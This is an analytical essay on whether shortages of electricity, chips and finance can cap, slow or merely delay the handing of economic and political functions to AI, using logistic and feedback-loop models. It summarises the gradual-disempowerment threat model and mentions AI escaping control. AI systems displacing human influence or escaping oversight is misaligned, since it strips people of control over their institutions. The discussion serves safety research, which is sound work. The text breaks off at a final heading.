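# Energy, Chips and Finance as Limits on Handing Functions to AI

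## Feedback loops, limits to growth and the delegation of functions to AI

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. These centres use large amounts of electricity and cost so much that their owners often need outside money. As firms and governments hand more work to AI, they need more power, chips and finance, and any of these can run short. A shortage might hold back the gradual transfer to AI of functions that people have always performed in the economy, government and cultural life. Some researchers think that this transfer, carried far enough, would leave people with little influence over their own institutions. If they are right, it matters whether scarcity can restrain the transfer or only delay it for a few years.

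The vocabulary for such questions comes from system dynamics, a method for studying how systems change over time when effects feed back on their causes. Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it in the 1950s, at first for corporate managers. General Electric could not explain a three-year cycle in employment at its appliance plants in Kentucky, and Forrester showed by hand calculation that the firm's own hiring and layoff rules caused it.

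### Loops, delays and dominance

The field's basic drawing is the causal loop diagram, in which words stand for quantities and arrows for causes. A plus sign on an arrow means that, other things being equal, the two quantities move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. In a lake, for example, more fish lay more eggs, and more eggs produce more fish. Both arrows carry a plus sign, and a change in the number of fish leads to further change in the same direction, so the loop is reinforcing. But more fish also leave less food for each (minus), less food for each causes more deaths (minus), and more deaths mean fewer fish (minus). This loop counteracts the original change, so it is balancing. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if the number is odd.

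Such a diagram leaves out how strong each arrow is, so nobody can read the future of the lake off it. For that one needs an equation. Let N be the number of fish, K the number that the lake can feed indefinitely (its carrying capacity), and r the yearly growth rate when food is plentiful. The simplest equation that contains both loops is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where the left side is the number of fish that the lake gains per year. The factor rN expresses the reinforcing loop and the bracket expresses the balancing one. Suppose that r is 10 per cent and K is 10,000. A stock of 100 fish then gains about 10 a year, and the bracket hardly matters. At 5,000 fish the gain is 250 a year, the most it will ever be. At 9,000 it is down to 90, and at 10,000 it is nil. Nothing outside the lake has changed in the meantime, and the same two loops have operated throughout. Births had the greater effect early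 on and the shortage of food had it later, a change that practitioners call a shift in dominance.

Donella Meadows gives a less tidy case in *Why Systems Surprise Us*, a chapter of her textbook *Thinking in Systems*. The spruce budworm is an insect that kills fir and spruce in North American forests. In most years birds, a spider, a parasitic wasp and several diseases keep it scarce, because the predators breed faster when there are more budworms. Beyond a certain density the predators cannot breed any faster, and an outbreak follows. It lasts six to ten years and ends when the budworms have eaten the firs they live on. A balancing loop can therefore hold for decades and still fail once growth pushes the system beyond the range in which the loop works.

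Suppose that a shortage of food affects the number of fish in the lake only some years later, when too few young fish reach maturity, so that the bracket depends on the number of fish at an earlier date. The stock can then keep growing after it has passed what the lake can feed. Whether it does so depends on the growth rate multiplied by the delay, so a faster-growing system overshoots at a shorter delay. At 10 per cent a year, the stock still approaches the limit smoothly if the delay is under about four years. With a longer delay it overshoots and swings around the limit, and with a delay of more than about sixteen years the swings never die out.

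People cope badly with delays. *System Dynamics Modeling* (Sterman, 2001) describes a classroom board game in which players run a simple supply chain for beer, with one product, one supplier and one customer each. They regularly produce large swings in stocks and orders, at average costs ten times higher than necessary. The paper also reports research in which people ignored time delays they knew about, which suggests that better information alone would not solve the problem.

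### The limits-to-growth pattern

The phrase "limits to growth" comes from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. It presented the results of a computer model of the world that they built at MIT for the Club of Rome, an association concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. The model tracked five quantities: population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Population and capital each grew through a reinforcing loop, and the other three limited that growth.

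*The Limits to Growth* uses a French children's riddle to show how suddenly growth can reach a limit. A water lily that doubles in size every day will cover a pond in thirty days. It covers half the pond on the twenty-ninth day, so an owner who waits until then has one day left to act.

More useful for the present subject is the series of runs in which the modellers removed one limit after another.

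| Assumption in the model | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| No major change in the world system | Depletion of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, with recycling that cuts the need for new ones to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output at a quarter | Shortage of food |
| The same, with twice the yield from farmland | Pollution |
| The same, with perfect voluntary birth control as well | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution together |

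In every run, growth ended before 2100. Each remedy delayed the end until something else became scarce enough to stop growth. The modellers stressed that the outputs were not predictions and that only the general shape of the curves was meaningful.

Critics also attacked the shape. Allen Kneese and Ronald Riker, of the research institute Resources for the Future, told the US Congress in 1973 that the modellers had biased their case by making population, capital and pollution grow exponentially in every run while technology could improve only in separate steps. The economist Julian Simon objected that what counts as a resource changes with circumstances. Europeans worried for centuries about running out of timber for ships, until shipbuilders turned to iron and steel. Both objections have merit, and they apply at least as strongly to computing, where the technology for getting more out of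 a given chip or kilowatt-hour also improves year after year. But they concern how far off the limit is and whether it moves, and they leave the logic of the pattern intact.

Peter Senge, a management scholar, later turned the pattern into a tool for organisations in his book *The Fifth Discipline*. He described "system archetypes", recurring arrangements of loops found in different settings, all built from three elements that the classroom *Notes from The Fifth Discipline* list as reinforcing feedback, balancing feedback and delay. In the limits-to-growth archetype, a reinforcing loop and a balancing loop operate together. Effort succeeds at first, which encourages more effort, but eventually the same effort achieves less and less. The Systems Thinker's *Systems Archetypes as Dynamic Theories* advises managers to remove the constraint rather than push harder on growth. A company short of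 electricity follows this advice when it buys its own generators. People who hope the constraint will restrain AI want the opposite outcome, but the industry has strong reasons to remove it.

A related archetype, "Growth and Underinvestment", may fit AI more closely than the picture of a finite lake. In this archetype, the limit is productive capacity, which investment can enlarge if it comes early enough and on a sufficient scale. Power stations and chip factories are examples of such capacity. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) notes that a generating plant can take several years to build, so investment has to come well before the capacity is needed. The Systems Thinker's *Systems Archetypes III* (2016) similarly notes that the long-run behaviour of this whole family of archetypes depends on when people act as well as on what they do.

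### Overshoot and collapse

The Club of Rome report distinguishes three ways a growing population can meet its limit. It can level off smoothly below the limit. It can pass the limit and fall back, perhaps with some oscillation. Or it can pass the limit and, while above it, use up something the limit depends on. Deer and goats without natural enemies do this when they overgraze their range. The soil erodes and the land then feeds fewer animals than before, which corresponds to a fall in K in the equation for the lake.

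Sterman's examples of failed policies include the attempt to protect George's Bank, off the Atlantic coast of North America, which was once the richest fishery in the world. Governments imposed 200-mile territorial limits and fishing quotas, but by the mid-1990s many species were commercially extinct, the fleets were idle and the local economies were in depression.

Whether growth ends in a plateau or a collapse thus depends largely on whether it destroys what supports it. For AI, this probably differs by input. A data centre that uses a power station's output today does not reduce what the station can generate tomorrow, and unmet demand for chips does not damage the factories that make them. But heavy losses can destroy investors' confidence, and with it the supply of money for further building, so a collapse seems most plausible in finance.

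### Delegation and its two measures

Growth here means growth in delegation, which is handing an AI system a function that people used to perform or decide, such as a job, a ruling or an allocation of money. Delegation can be measured by the volume of work the system does or by its authority to decide, and one can be high while the other is low.

The amount of work an AI system does is a poor guide to how much authority it has. A health insurer might have an AI system read every claim, summarise the medical records and draft a reply, several hundred thousand times a year, while a clerk checks and approves each one. The system has almost no authority in this arrangement, unless the clerk approves the drafts without reading them, in which case the system decides the claims in practice. If the insurer's board asks an AI system once a year to decide which treatments the policy covers, and adopts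 the answer without discussion, the system produces only one document but makes the decision that matters most to the policyholders.

Both measures have counterparts in the literature. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to AI without any takeover, calls for statistics on AI's share of gross domestic product, which is close to a measure of volume. It also calls for measures of authority, namely the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make and the amount of money they spend without supervision. The distinction matters because a shortage of compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run AI models, directly limits the volume of work, but its effect on authority is much less obvious.

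### Gradual disempowerment as a reinforcing loop

Most accounts of catastrophe from AI involve a fairly sudden event, such as a system escaping control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a slow one could end as badly. Reduced to steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well at present. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems cannot function without human labour and thought.
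2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people across most of that labour and thought.
3. Competition will press firms and states to make the substitution, and those that refuse will lose ground to those that do not.
4. As human participation falls, people lose their means of steering, and institutions lose their reasons to be responsive.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others, since economic power buys political influence and both shape culture.
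6. The likely end is that people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps irreversibly.

The most original part of the paper is about institutions' dependence on people, which it supports with history and economic figures. About 70 per cent of US output goes to consumer spending, and for over a century about 60 per cent has gone to paying for labour, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. States that live on oil revenue have less reason to do so and have tended to be less accountable to their citizens. The same might happen in a state that lived on taxes from AI companies.

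One objection is that the systems check one another, since governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these channels carry harmful influence as readily as good, and they cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to shape policy and attitudes. They add that a remedy in one place can shift the burden elsewhere. If a government redistributes the profits of AI to citizens who no longer earn wages, for example, it protects their income but makes them dependent on the government. The reply is good, but it shows only that the checks could fail, not that they will. The claim that AI will replace people across most cognitive work is also a forecast, and the paper gives no dates or speeds for any of these changes.

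The argument can be drawn as a loop. More delegation reduces human participation (minus). Less participation reduces the pressure on institutions to answer to people (plus), which reduces resistance to further delegation (plus). Less resistance leads to more delegation (minus). The two minus signs make the loop reinforcing. The paper's remarks on investment imply a second loop, in which more delegation brings AI suppliers more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing and better systems, AI work becomes cheaper, and firms delegate more.

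Neither loop contains a limit. They most resemble the archetype "Success to the Successful", in which two parties draw on the same resources and the one that is ahead keeps receiving more. The Systems Thinker distinguishes this archetype from the others in its group because its reinforcing loop does not run into a limit. When Kulveit and colleagues discuss scarcity, they expect people to suffer from it, because AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became hard to afford. On this view, a shortage of electricity might raise household bills without much reducing delegation.

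Power, chips and finance would affect delegation through the companion loop, which runs through the price of AI work. AI systems can multiply, in the paper's phrase, "at the cost of computing resources", and that cost need not stay low. More delegation requires more electricity. Where the grid cannot deliver it, new data centres wait or pay more, AI work becomes scarce and expensive, and firms delegate less, which makes this a balancing loop. Chips create a second balancing loop because a few manufacturers can expand only so fast. Finance creates a third because companies must pay for data centres before the revenue arrives, and lenders who have already lent a great deal may demand a higher return, which makes the next data centre harder to justify. At any given time, the three together set a supply ceiling, the most delegated work that the available power, chips and finance can support,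 and the scarcest of them is the binding limit. All three act on the price and quantity of AI work, and none restores the pressure that people exert on institutions. It remains an open question whether these loops slow delegation, delay its arrival at the same point, or do neither.

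## What it means for a limit to slow, delay, cap or prevent delegation

People say that a shortage has slowed AI both when a data centre opens two years late and when it is never built. The difference matters to anyone who hopes that scarcity will preserve human influence. We can distinguish the two cases by comparing two paths for the volume of delegated work. The free path is the one it would follow if power, chips and finance were unlimited, and the actual path is the one it follows under the limit.

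A limit delays delegation if delegation follows the path it would have taken without the limit, but a fixed time later. If the delay is two years, delegated work reaches every level two years late, whether that level is ten times today's or ten thousand times. A limit slows delegation if it lowers the growth rate for as long as it binds. The delay then grows with each higher level until the limit stops binding, and stays constant after that. A limit caps delegation if delegated work never passes a certain level. A cap prevents the loss of human influence if it is below the level at which people would lose influence over their institutions.

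To prevent delegation, a limit must cap AI use at the right level, and nobody has established what that level is. There may be no single right level, because the amount of work delegated to AI is a poor guide to how much authority goes with it.

### A growth model with a moving ceiling

The equation for the fish in the lake can produce all of these outcomes if its letters take on new meanings:

dD/dt = rD(1 − D/K)

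Here D is the volume of delegated work, r is the rate at which it would grow if nothing were scarce, and K is the supply ceiling. The bracket now stands for the effect of scarce power, chips and finance. The lake had a fixed K. Companies that build power stations and chip factories raise K, so it has to vary with time. Lopez, Morin and Suslov (2010), in *Logistic Models with Time-Dependent Coefficients and Some of Their Applications*, give the exact solution for that case. With a constant r it reads

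1/D(t) = e^(−rt)/D(0) + r ∫₀ᵗ e^(−r(t−s))/K(s) ds

Delegated work today is a weighted harmonic mean of the starting amount and all the ceilings since, so it is closer to the lowest of these values than an ordinary weighted average would be. Recent ceilings have more weight. If delegated work would triple every year without a ceiling, the weight of any given year's ceiling falls by two-thirds with each further year. The result depends on how the ceiling, K, changes over time, and four patterns cover most of what might happen.

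Suppose first that K stays at 4 forever, while D starts at 1 and would triple every year without the limit. D is 2 after one year, 3 after two, 3.6 after three and about 3.9 after four. D never reaches 4, so the limit is a cap.

If K stays at 4 for five years and then jumps so high that it no longer matters, D stands at 3.95 at the jump, a level the free path passes after a year and a quarter. From then on D triples yearly and stays three and three-quarter years behind the free path. This is a delay, somewhat shorter than the shortage because D still had room to grow when the shortage began. *Carrying capacity* (Meyer and Ausubel, 1999) studied a smoother version, in which new technologies raise the limit along an S-shaped curve. It re-analysed the growth of the English and Japanese populations, and in each case two pulses, with one change of limit, appeared to fit. An observer near the end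 of the first pulse would have had good reason to report a cap.

In the third pattern K grows steadily at a rate g that is lower than r. Write s for the share D/K. D grows at the rate r(1 − s) and K at the rate g. As long as D grows faster, s rises, and a higher s reduces the growth of D. The two rates become equal when

s = 1 − g/r

and from then on D stays at that share of K and grows at g. Demand for AI work thus determines how close D comes to the ceiling, and the builders of power stations and chip factories determine how fast it grows in the long run. If K doubles yearly, D settles at 37 per cent of K when it would triple if free, and at 68 per cent when it would grow ninefold. In both cases it ends up doubling yearly. This is slowing, with no cap anywhere.

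Finally, K may grow faster than r. D then becomes an ever smaller fraction of K, the bracket approaches 1, and the limit causes only a short delay. If K starts at 4 and quadruples yearly while D would triple without the limit, the lag approaches about seven months and stays there. A moving ceiling therefore slows delegation if g is below r, but merely delays it if g is above r.

### A worked example

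Let D start at 1 and triple yearly when free, and let K start at 4 and double yearly. The numbers are illustrative and rest on no measurement of AI. The solution becomes approximately

D = 3ᵗ / (0.32 + 0.68 × 1.5ᵗ)

with t in years. The table gives the time at which D reaches each level.

| Level of delegated work | Years on the free path | Years under the doubling ceiling | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
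| 10 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 4.3 |

The gap in the last column widens by about 1.2 years with each tenfold increase, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 years with annual doubling and 2.1 years with annual tripling. The length of the delay therefore depends on the level of delegation, whereas a fixed delay would make every entry in that column the same.

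The size of the gap depends on the form of the bracket, which is a guess about how early firms feel a shortage. If they felt nothing until D reached K, and D then kept pace with K, D would reach the ceiling after 3.4 years, pass 100 after 4.6 and pass 1,000 after 8.0. The gaps would shrink to about half a year at 100 and 1.7 years at 1,000. They would still widen with the threshold, so that pattern depends less on the guess than any single entry in the table does.

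The model treats r as constant, although the stock of functions that people perform is finite and demand must weaken as firms hand over the easiest ones. It also treats K as independent of D, although some limits respond to the growth they restrain.

### A limiter that reacts to growth

Lenders may become warier as debts mount, and legislators stricter as harms accumulate. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes a small model of a limit that responds in this way, built at AI Safety Camp in 2026. It has two quantities, a self-reinforcing capacity and a limiter that grows in response to the gap between them. They report that capacity levels off only if the gap converts into new limiter faster than capacity accelerates. If the two rates are equal, capacity grows linearly, and if the limiter is slower, capacity keeps growing exponentially.

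The simplest equations that reproduce this, with C for capacity and L for the limiter, are

dC/dt = a(C − L)
dL/dt = c(C − L)

where a is the rate at which capacity accelerates and c is the rate at which the gap turns into new limiter. Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap C − L changes at the rate a − c. If c is larger than a, the gap shrinks towards zero and both quantities stop growing. If c equals a, the gap stays constant and capacity rises by the same amount every year. If c is smaller, the gap grows exponentially and so does capacity, though only at the rate a − c. In the vocabulary of the four outcomes, a fast limiter produces a cap and a slow one produces slowing.

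The equations also support the claim that all other parameters change only the scale and the timing. If the limiter starts at zero, capacity levels off at its starting value multiplied by c/(c − a). If the limiter responds twice as fast as capacity accelerates, capacity stops at double its starting size. If it responds only 10 per cent faster, capacity stops at eleven times its starting size and takes much longer to get there. So even a limiter that passes the test may set a cap too high to prevent any delegation.

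A stronger reason for caution is that the limiter never weakens in these equations, whereas lenders forget old losses and governments repeal laws. If L also decays at 10 per cent a year, with a at 0.5 and c at 1, capacity grows for ever at about 7 per cent a year instead of levelling off, doubling roughly every nine years. Any decay rate above zero has the same kind of effect. A reactive limit is therefore a true cap only if it never weakens. Otherwise it slows growth, although the slowing may be severe.

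### A ban, a queue and a crash

The definitions look tidy on paper, so it is worth trying them on events that resist classification.

If a country permanently forbids its courts to delegate rulings to AI, it caps that one function, while total delegated work keeps growing. The total may even grow slightly faster, since other customers can use the power and chips that the courts do not. A permanent ban on all further delegation would cap the total, and whether it prevented the loss of influence would depend on how far delegation had already gone. But a ban lasts only as long as governments enforce it. Suppose that in the worked example a general ban takes effect after three years, when D is about 10, and a new government lifts it five years later. If companies have kept building in the meantime, K has risen from 32 to 1,024, which leaves D a lot of room to grow. D then reaches 100 about four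 years later than it would have without the ban, 1,000 about 2.9 years later and 10,000 about 1.8 years later. The lag shrinks as the threshold rises, which is the reverse of slowing and fits none of the four definitions exactly. If the ban also stops the building, K stands still too, both resume where they left off, and the result is a pure delay of five years. A ban on use alone therefore delays delegation less than a ban of the same length that also halts construction.

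Lopez and colleagues provide a biological parallel to limits that slow growth without lowering its ceiling. They fitted their equation to sunflowers that grew to 254.5 centimetres, assuming that the plants grew for about fourteen hours a day and not at all at night. They calculated that under constant light the plants would reach half their final height after about 20 days instead of 34, but the final height would be the same.

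A five-year grid queue is a plain delay if the wait stays at five years. Capacity then joins the grid along the same curve as the applications, five years later, and in the long run D also lags by five years. But as long as the wait keeps lengthening, the queue slows delegation. Suppose applications grow at a steady rate and the wait for projects being connected rises by six months each year. Connected capacity then grows at half the rate of applications. A headline figure for the queue's present length doesn't show whether the wait is getting longer, so it can't be used to tell a delay from a slowdown.

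Builders may also wait to see revenue before they apply for a connection. The ceiling then depends on how much work AI systems did some years earlier. *Punctuated evolution due to delayed carrying capacity* (2009) analyses growth under such a delayed ceiling. For some parameter values, growth proceeds in steps, each about as long as the delay, and has no upper bound. Anyone who measured growth in the middle of a step would think it had stopped for good.

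How long a financial crash delays delegation depends on whether K returns to its earlier path or only to its earlier growth rate. Suppose that in the worked example lenders withdraw, K stays at 32 for two years, and it then resumes doubling from there. D reaches 100 about 1.7 years late and 1,000 about 1.9 years late, and the lag settles at two years. If lenders instead return K at once to the path it would have followed, D reaches 1,000 only about two months late, because the weights on old ceilings in the exact solution soon become negligible. A crash has a lasting effect on the pace of delegation only if K grows more slowly afterwards, for instance because lenders demand a higher return for many years.

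### What the early part of the curve hides

All of these cases took the ceiling's future course as given, but an observer of real delegation sees only the curve so far. Far below the ceiling K, the curve is almost exponential, so it looks much the same whatever K is. *Logistic and θ-logistic models in population dynamics* (2020) notes the same near-exponential growth in populations. Suppose one path triples yearly from 1 without limit, while another starts at the same point and rate but has a permanent ceiling at 1,000. They reach 9 and 8.9 after two years, and 81 and 75 after four. No plausible measure of delegated work would detect those differences. After six years the difference is plain, at 729 and 422, but by then the capped path has covered two-fifths of the distance to its ceiling.

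The warning can come even later. Lopez and colleagues also solve a variant of the equation in which the brake depends on a power θ of the quantity that grows. If θ is 4, the growth rate has fallen by only about 6 per cent when the quantity is halfway to the ceiling, compared with 50 per cent in the simple equation.

A smooth curve can also hide a limit that is already binding. In the worked example, D grows by factors of 2.24, 2.17, 2.12 and 2.09 in its first four years, which looks on a chart like healthy exponential growth, a little faster than doubling. The chart doesn't show that delegated work would have tripled each year without the ceiling. Detecting the limit requires other evidence, such as rising computing prices or suppliers turning customers away.

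Fitting a curve to past data can leave it unclear whether growth will level off, as a dispute over AI capability shows, although capability is a different quantity from delegation. METR, a research non-profit, estimates each AI system's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a professional, that the system completes half the time. METR found that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading systems and placed its turning point in June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller average error than METR's exponential, but they concede that the comparison is unfair because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, while they fitted the horizon itself, which gives the latest and largest values most of the weight. They conclude that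 the data alone cannot rule out either shape.

Their explanation for the apparent exponential is relevant to ceilings that rise in steps. They suppose that overall capability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, and prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing rapidly until the last one has passed its turning point. They estimate that the general abilities of language models reached that point in November 2024, and that the gains from training models to reason step by step would reach it in June 2026. After that, growth would need a new breakthrough.

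*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay replying to them, points out that the next system released after their analysis landed above their curve. It adds older cases of the same mistake, such as solar power forecasters who year after year expected installations to level off, though they kept growing. The essay grants that every exponential ends, but proposes that a trend in a process one does not understand will on average last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, this rule gives AI progress another seven years, with a 22 per cent chance that the trend breaks within two. The rule is a reasonable default for people who don't understand the process, but it is less useful where somebody can count power stations and chip factories, and the essay itself recommends studying the process wherever possible.

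Better statistics have not removed the ambiguity. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's data with the same underlying model, one of them an S-curve with a ceiling, and finds that they describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. AI systems reach a horizon of one month in September 2028 on the plain exponential, in November 2027 on an accelerating curve, and almost never on the curve with a ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems, the latest released in May 2026, and do not dispute the exponential growth so far. But they find that a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The shape of such a curve therefore depends partly on its unit, and delegated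 work is harder to chart because it has no agreed unit.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* examines the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, which followed S-curves. The estimate of an outbreak's final size settled down only once the data ran slightly past the turning point, which is too late to be of much use. Knowledge from outside the case counts improved the estimate sooner. Mosquitoes in the affected areas become scarce from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016, and the estimates converged when the assumed turning point was close to the true one. For delegation, the comparable outside knowledge is how fast grid operators, chip manufacturers and lenders can expand what they supply.

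## What published feedback models of AI growth include and leave out

Several research groups have already put knowledge of this sort, or guesses at it, into feedback models. Some model how fast computing can grow, and others model how people lose influence to AI. The two kinds of model have developed mostly separately, which limits what we can learn from either about scarcity and delegation.

### How companies respond to a shortage

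Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, drew the growth of AI as a causal loop diagram with six reinforcing loops and no equations. Larger models perform better, better performance attracts investment, and investment pays for still larger models. Investment also creates hype, which attracts more investment. Good results add to the hype, which puts pressure on rival companies to invest so they don't fall behind. Money buys chips and data centres, which make larger models possible, and larger models need more hardware.

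The only balancing loop comes from scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the compute spent on it. Each further gain takes a larger multiple of these inputs. The researchers cite an estimate that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65 to about 75 per cent, and that a trillion-dollar model would reach just over 91 per cent. The other six loops are reinforcing, but one strong balancing loop can outweigh several weak reinforcing ones. Some of the six also share arrows, such as the one from investment to larger models.

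The researchers list six barriers to growth, but only one, diminishing returns, acts as a brake in their main diagram. The others are exhausted training data, poor returns on investment, a shortage of energy, accountability for environmental damage, and organised resistance. The diagram has arrows from hardware to emissions and resource use but none back, because the researchers saw no mechanism that made companies answer for the damage. They also wrote, in January 2025, that capital was "not yet scarce", although they cited an estimate that some of the largest companies needed roughly $600 billion of annual revenue to break even on their data centres and were about $500 billion short. That judgement is now almost two years old and needs checking against current evidence.

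Smaller diagrams then show how the industry responds to three of the barriers. Companies answer diminishing returns with more and better hardware. Efficient chips use less energy per computation, but they also encourage more computing, which is a rebound effect. The researchers cite a forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will be 24 times more power-efficient than the run behind Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, but 5,000 times larger. They would need about 200 times as much power, or more than 5 gigawatts (GW) instead of 27 megawatts. The forecast shows growth outpacing efficiency, which could happen without any rebound if demand were rising for other reasons. The researchers concede that the strength of the rebound effect is still unclear.

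Companies that run short of human-written text can train on synthetic data, which existing AI models generate. The researchers classify this as "fixes that fail", an archetype in which a quick remedy has side effects that bring the problem back. Synthetic text makes authentic text harder to recognise. It can also spread misinformation and cause "model collapse", in which each generation of models trains on the errors of the one before. The researchers acknowledge that others expect better-chosen data to keep progress going.

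The researchers' account of the energy shortage matters most for delegation. Companies respond to the shortage by investing in gas, coal, nuclear and renewable power. The researchers call this "shifting the burden" because the quick remedy makes the industry dependent on ever more energy and draws attention away from what they see as the fundamental remedy, frugal AI. Whether this response counts as a failure depends on the goal. If the goal is for AI to use fewer resources, new power stations postpone the real solution. If the question is whether scarcity restrains delegation, new power stations raise the limit on supply, and the diagram shows that the industry has a way to do this. The researchers consider the relief temporary, but their diagram has no numbers, so we can't tell from it whether the relief would last three years or thirty.

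### A grid, chip factories and a minimum

Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, in *Feeding the Machine*, supply numbers. Their simulation, which they presented in 2025 for the Norwegian advisory and certification company DNV, covers 1980 to 2060 and separates AI data centres from those for general computing, such as storage and web hosting. Each year the industry wants to build a certain number of data centres, and the share that it can build is

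share built = min(available grid power / power required, available chips / chips demanded)

Suppose the grid can supply 80 per cent of the power needed for the data centres companies want, and factories can supply 60 per cent of the chips. Companies then build 60 per cent of those centres, and a larger grid would not let them build more. The formula represents a binding limit exactly, and it allows the limit to switch between power and chips as either supply grows.

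In the base run the grid can grow by up to 15 GW a year, which is always enough. The energy demand of data centres more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060, even though chips become much more efficient. The modellers then cut the available grid power to 50 per cent and to 25 per cent. From the 2030s on, the shortage reduces AI's power capacity and energy use in proportion, while general computing is unaffected. One sentence in the paper says that competition for power also harms general computing, but the reported results show no such effect. When the modellers halve the computing performance of new chips, total energy demand is much lower for both AI and general-computing data centres.

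The grid probably copes comfortably in the base run because demand grows modestly, quadrupling in 35 years, or about 4 per cent a year. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the recent growth of data centres' power demand at 15 per cent a year, at which it would quadruple in a little over nine years. The comparison is rough, since that figure is global and the base-run results describe North America, but if demand grew at anything like that rate, 15 GW a year might well fall short.

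The model has nine main feedback loops, five reinforcing and four balancing, and none of the balancing loops represents a physical limit. In the balancing loops, demand weakens as new capacity satisfies it, high energy costs push operators towards efficient chips, high construction costs push them towards larger centres, and prices recover when competition eases. The shortage of power and chips appears in a reinforcing loop called "pressure buildup", in which companies that cannot build enough face more unmet demand and want to build even more. Grid expansion is also a reinforcing loop, in which more data centres put pressure on the grid, the pressure attracts investment, and after a delay the larger grid allows more data centres to connect. Two other reinforcing loops promote growth through chip production and chip technology, and the fifth concerns service quality, which declines when competition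 is fierce.

By treating grid expansion this way, the modellers assume that scarcity brings new supply. That may well be true, but whether it is true is a large part of any question about lasting limits. They acknowledge that they assume fairly smooth expansion, while real grids face regulatory delays, investment cycles and geopolitical risks. The simulation can therefore show how a tight grid would affect AI data centres, but not how likely a tight grid is. Finance plays a minor part. In the model, thinner profit margins leave companies with less to reinvest, but the paper mentions no lenders, debt or cost of capital.

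### Regulation as the limit

The AI Safety Camp project behind the capacity-and-limiter equations also produced a much larger model, in which governments limit growth. In its core loops, each advance in AI capability helps produce the next through better tools and more investment. Advances also cause harm and make a loss of control more likely, which creates public grievance and leads to regulation that slows further advances. Activists speed up this process and vested interests obstruct it. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying against restrictions, which creates a reinforcing loop by protecting the growth that produced those profits.

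Public grievance loses force at every step on its way into law, and every step takes time. The modellers therefore attach importance to anything that shortens the process or strengthens public pressure. Even a mild transparency law could help a government respond faster to the next incident, and public overreaction to an incident could make up for force lost at other steps.

Shortages of power, chips or money do not restrain anything in these core loops. Investment only feeds growth, and compute matters mainly as something governments could control. The model also stops short of the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. All quantities run from 0 to 1, and a capability of 1 stands for full artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever people can do. The modellers say many of their assumptions break down at that point, which is also where people could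 hand the most functions to AI.

### The planet as the limit

Two other papers look for limits in the Earth's resources. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, used the 2004 version of World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. They first tried to add a separate AI sector, but it needed more data than they could manage. Instead they assigned a share of industrial output to AI, converted it into carbon emissions and electronic waste, and added these to the model's pollution. Pollution then peaked later and 4 per cent higher than in the standard run, and in 2100 it was 45 per cent higher.

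The model adds a source of pollution, so it was bound to produce more pollution. The researchers call their work a proof of concept and warn that every coefficient could change by a factor of ten. Their runs illustrate how a small addition, under 4 per cent in 2040, can leave a large residue by the end of the century. The runs cannot show whether scarcity restrains AI, because the model contains no stock of compute or AI capital. AI spending is a share of industrial output, so it falls only if industrial output falls or someone changes the share.

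Nachtrieb and Smith ask how long energy resources would last if demand kept growing at a constant rate. The answer always has the form

t = k/r

where t is the time in years, r is the yearly growth rate, and k measures how far away the limit is on a logarithmic scale. The sunlight that reaches the Earth, for example, carries about 8,600 times as much energy as humanity now uses. The natural logarithm of 8,600 is about 9.1, which is the value of k. At 3 per cent growth, demand would match all of this sunlight after about 300 years, and at 15 per cent after about 60. Twice as much sunlight would add 23 years in the slow case and less than five in the fast one.

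The 60-year figure assumes that all energy use grows at the rate of AI, although by Nachtrieb and Smith's own figures AI accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. In their simulation, AI demand grows at 15 per cent and other demand at 2 per cent, and solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100. They are right that no finite source of energy can support steady exponential growth for long, but it does not follow that growth will be steady. The growth rate is an input to their model, and they refer to a manuscript by Turliuk and Sterman for the feedback loops that determine it. Nachtrieb and Smith discuss more expensive electricity, more efficient computing and a shortage of training data as things that could slow growth, but they simulate none of them.

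For handing functions to AI, the size of k is more informative than the years. If the ultimate limit is thousands of times present use, the Earth's energy will not limit growth for decades, even if growth is very fast. The speed at which people build power stations, transmission lines and chip factories could limit it sooner.

### Scarcity in models of disempowerment

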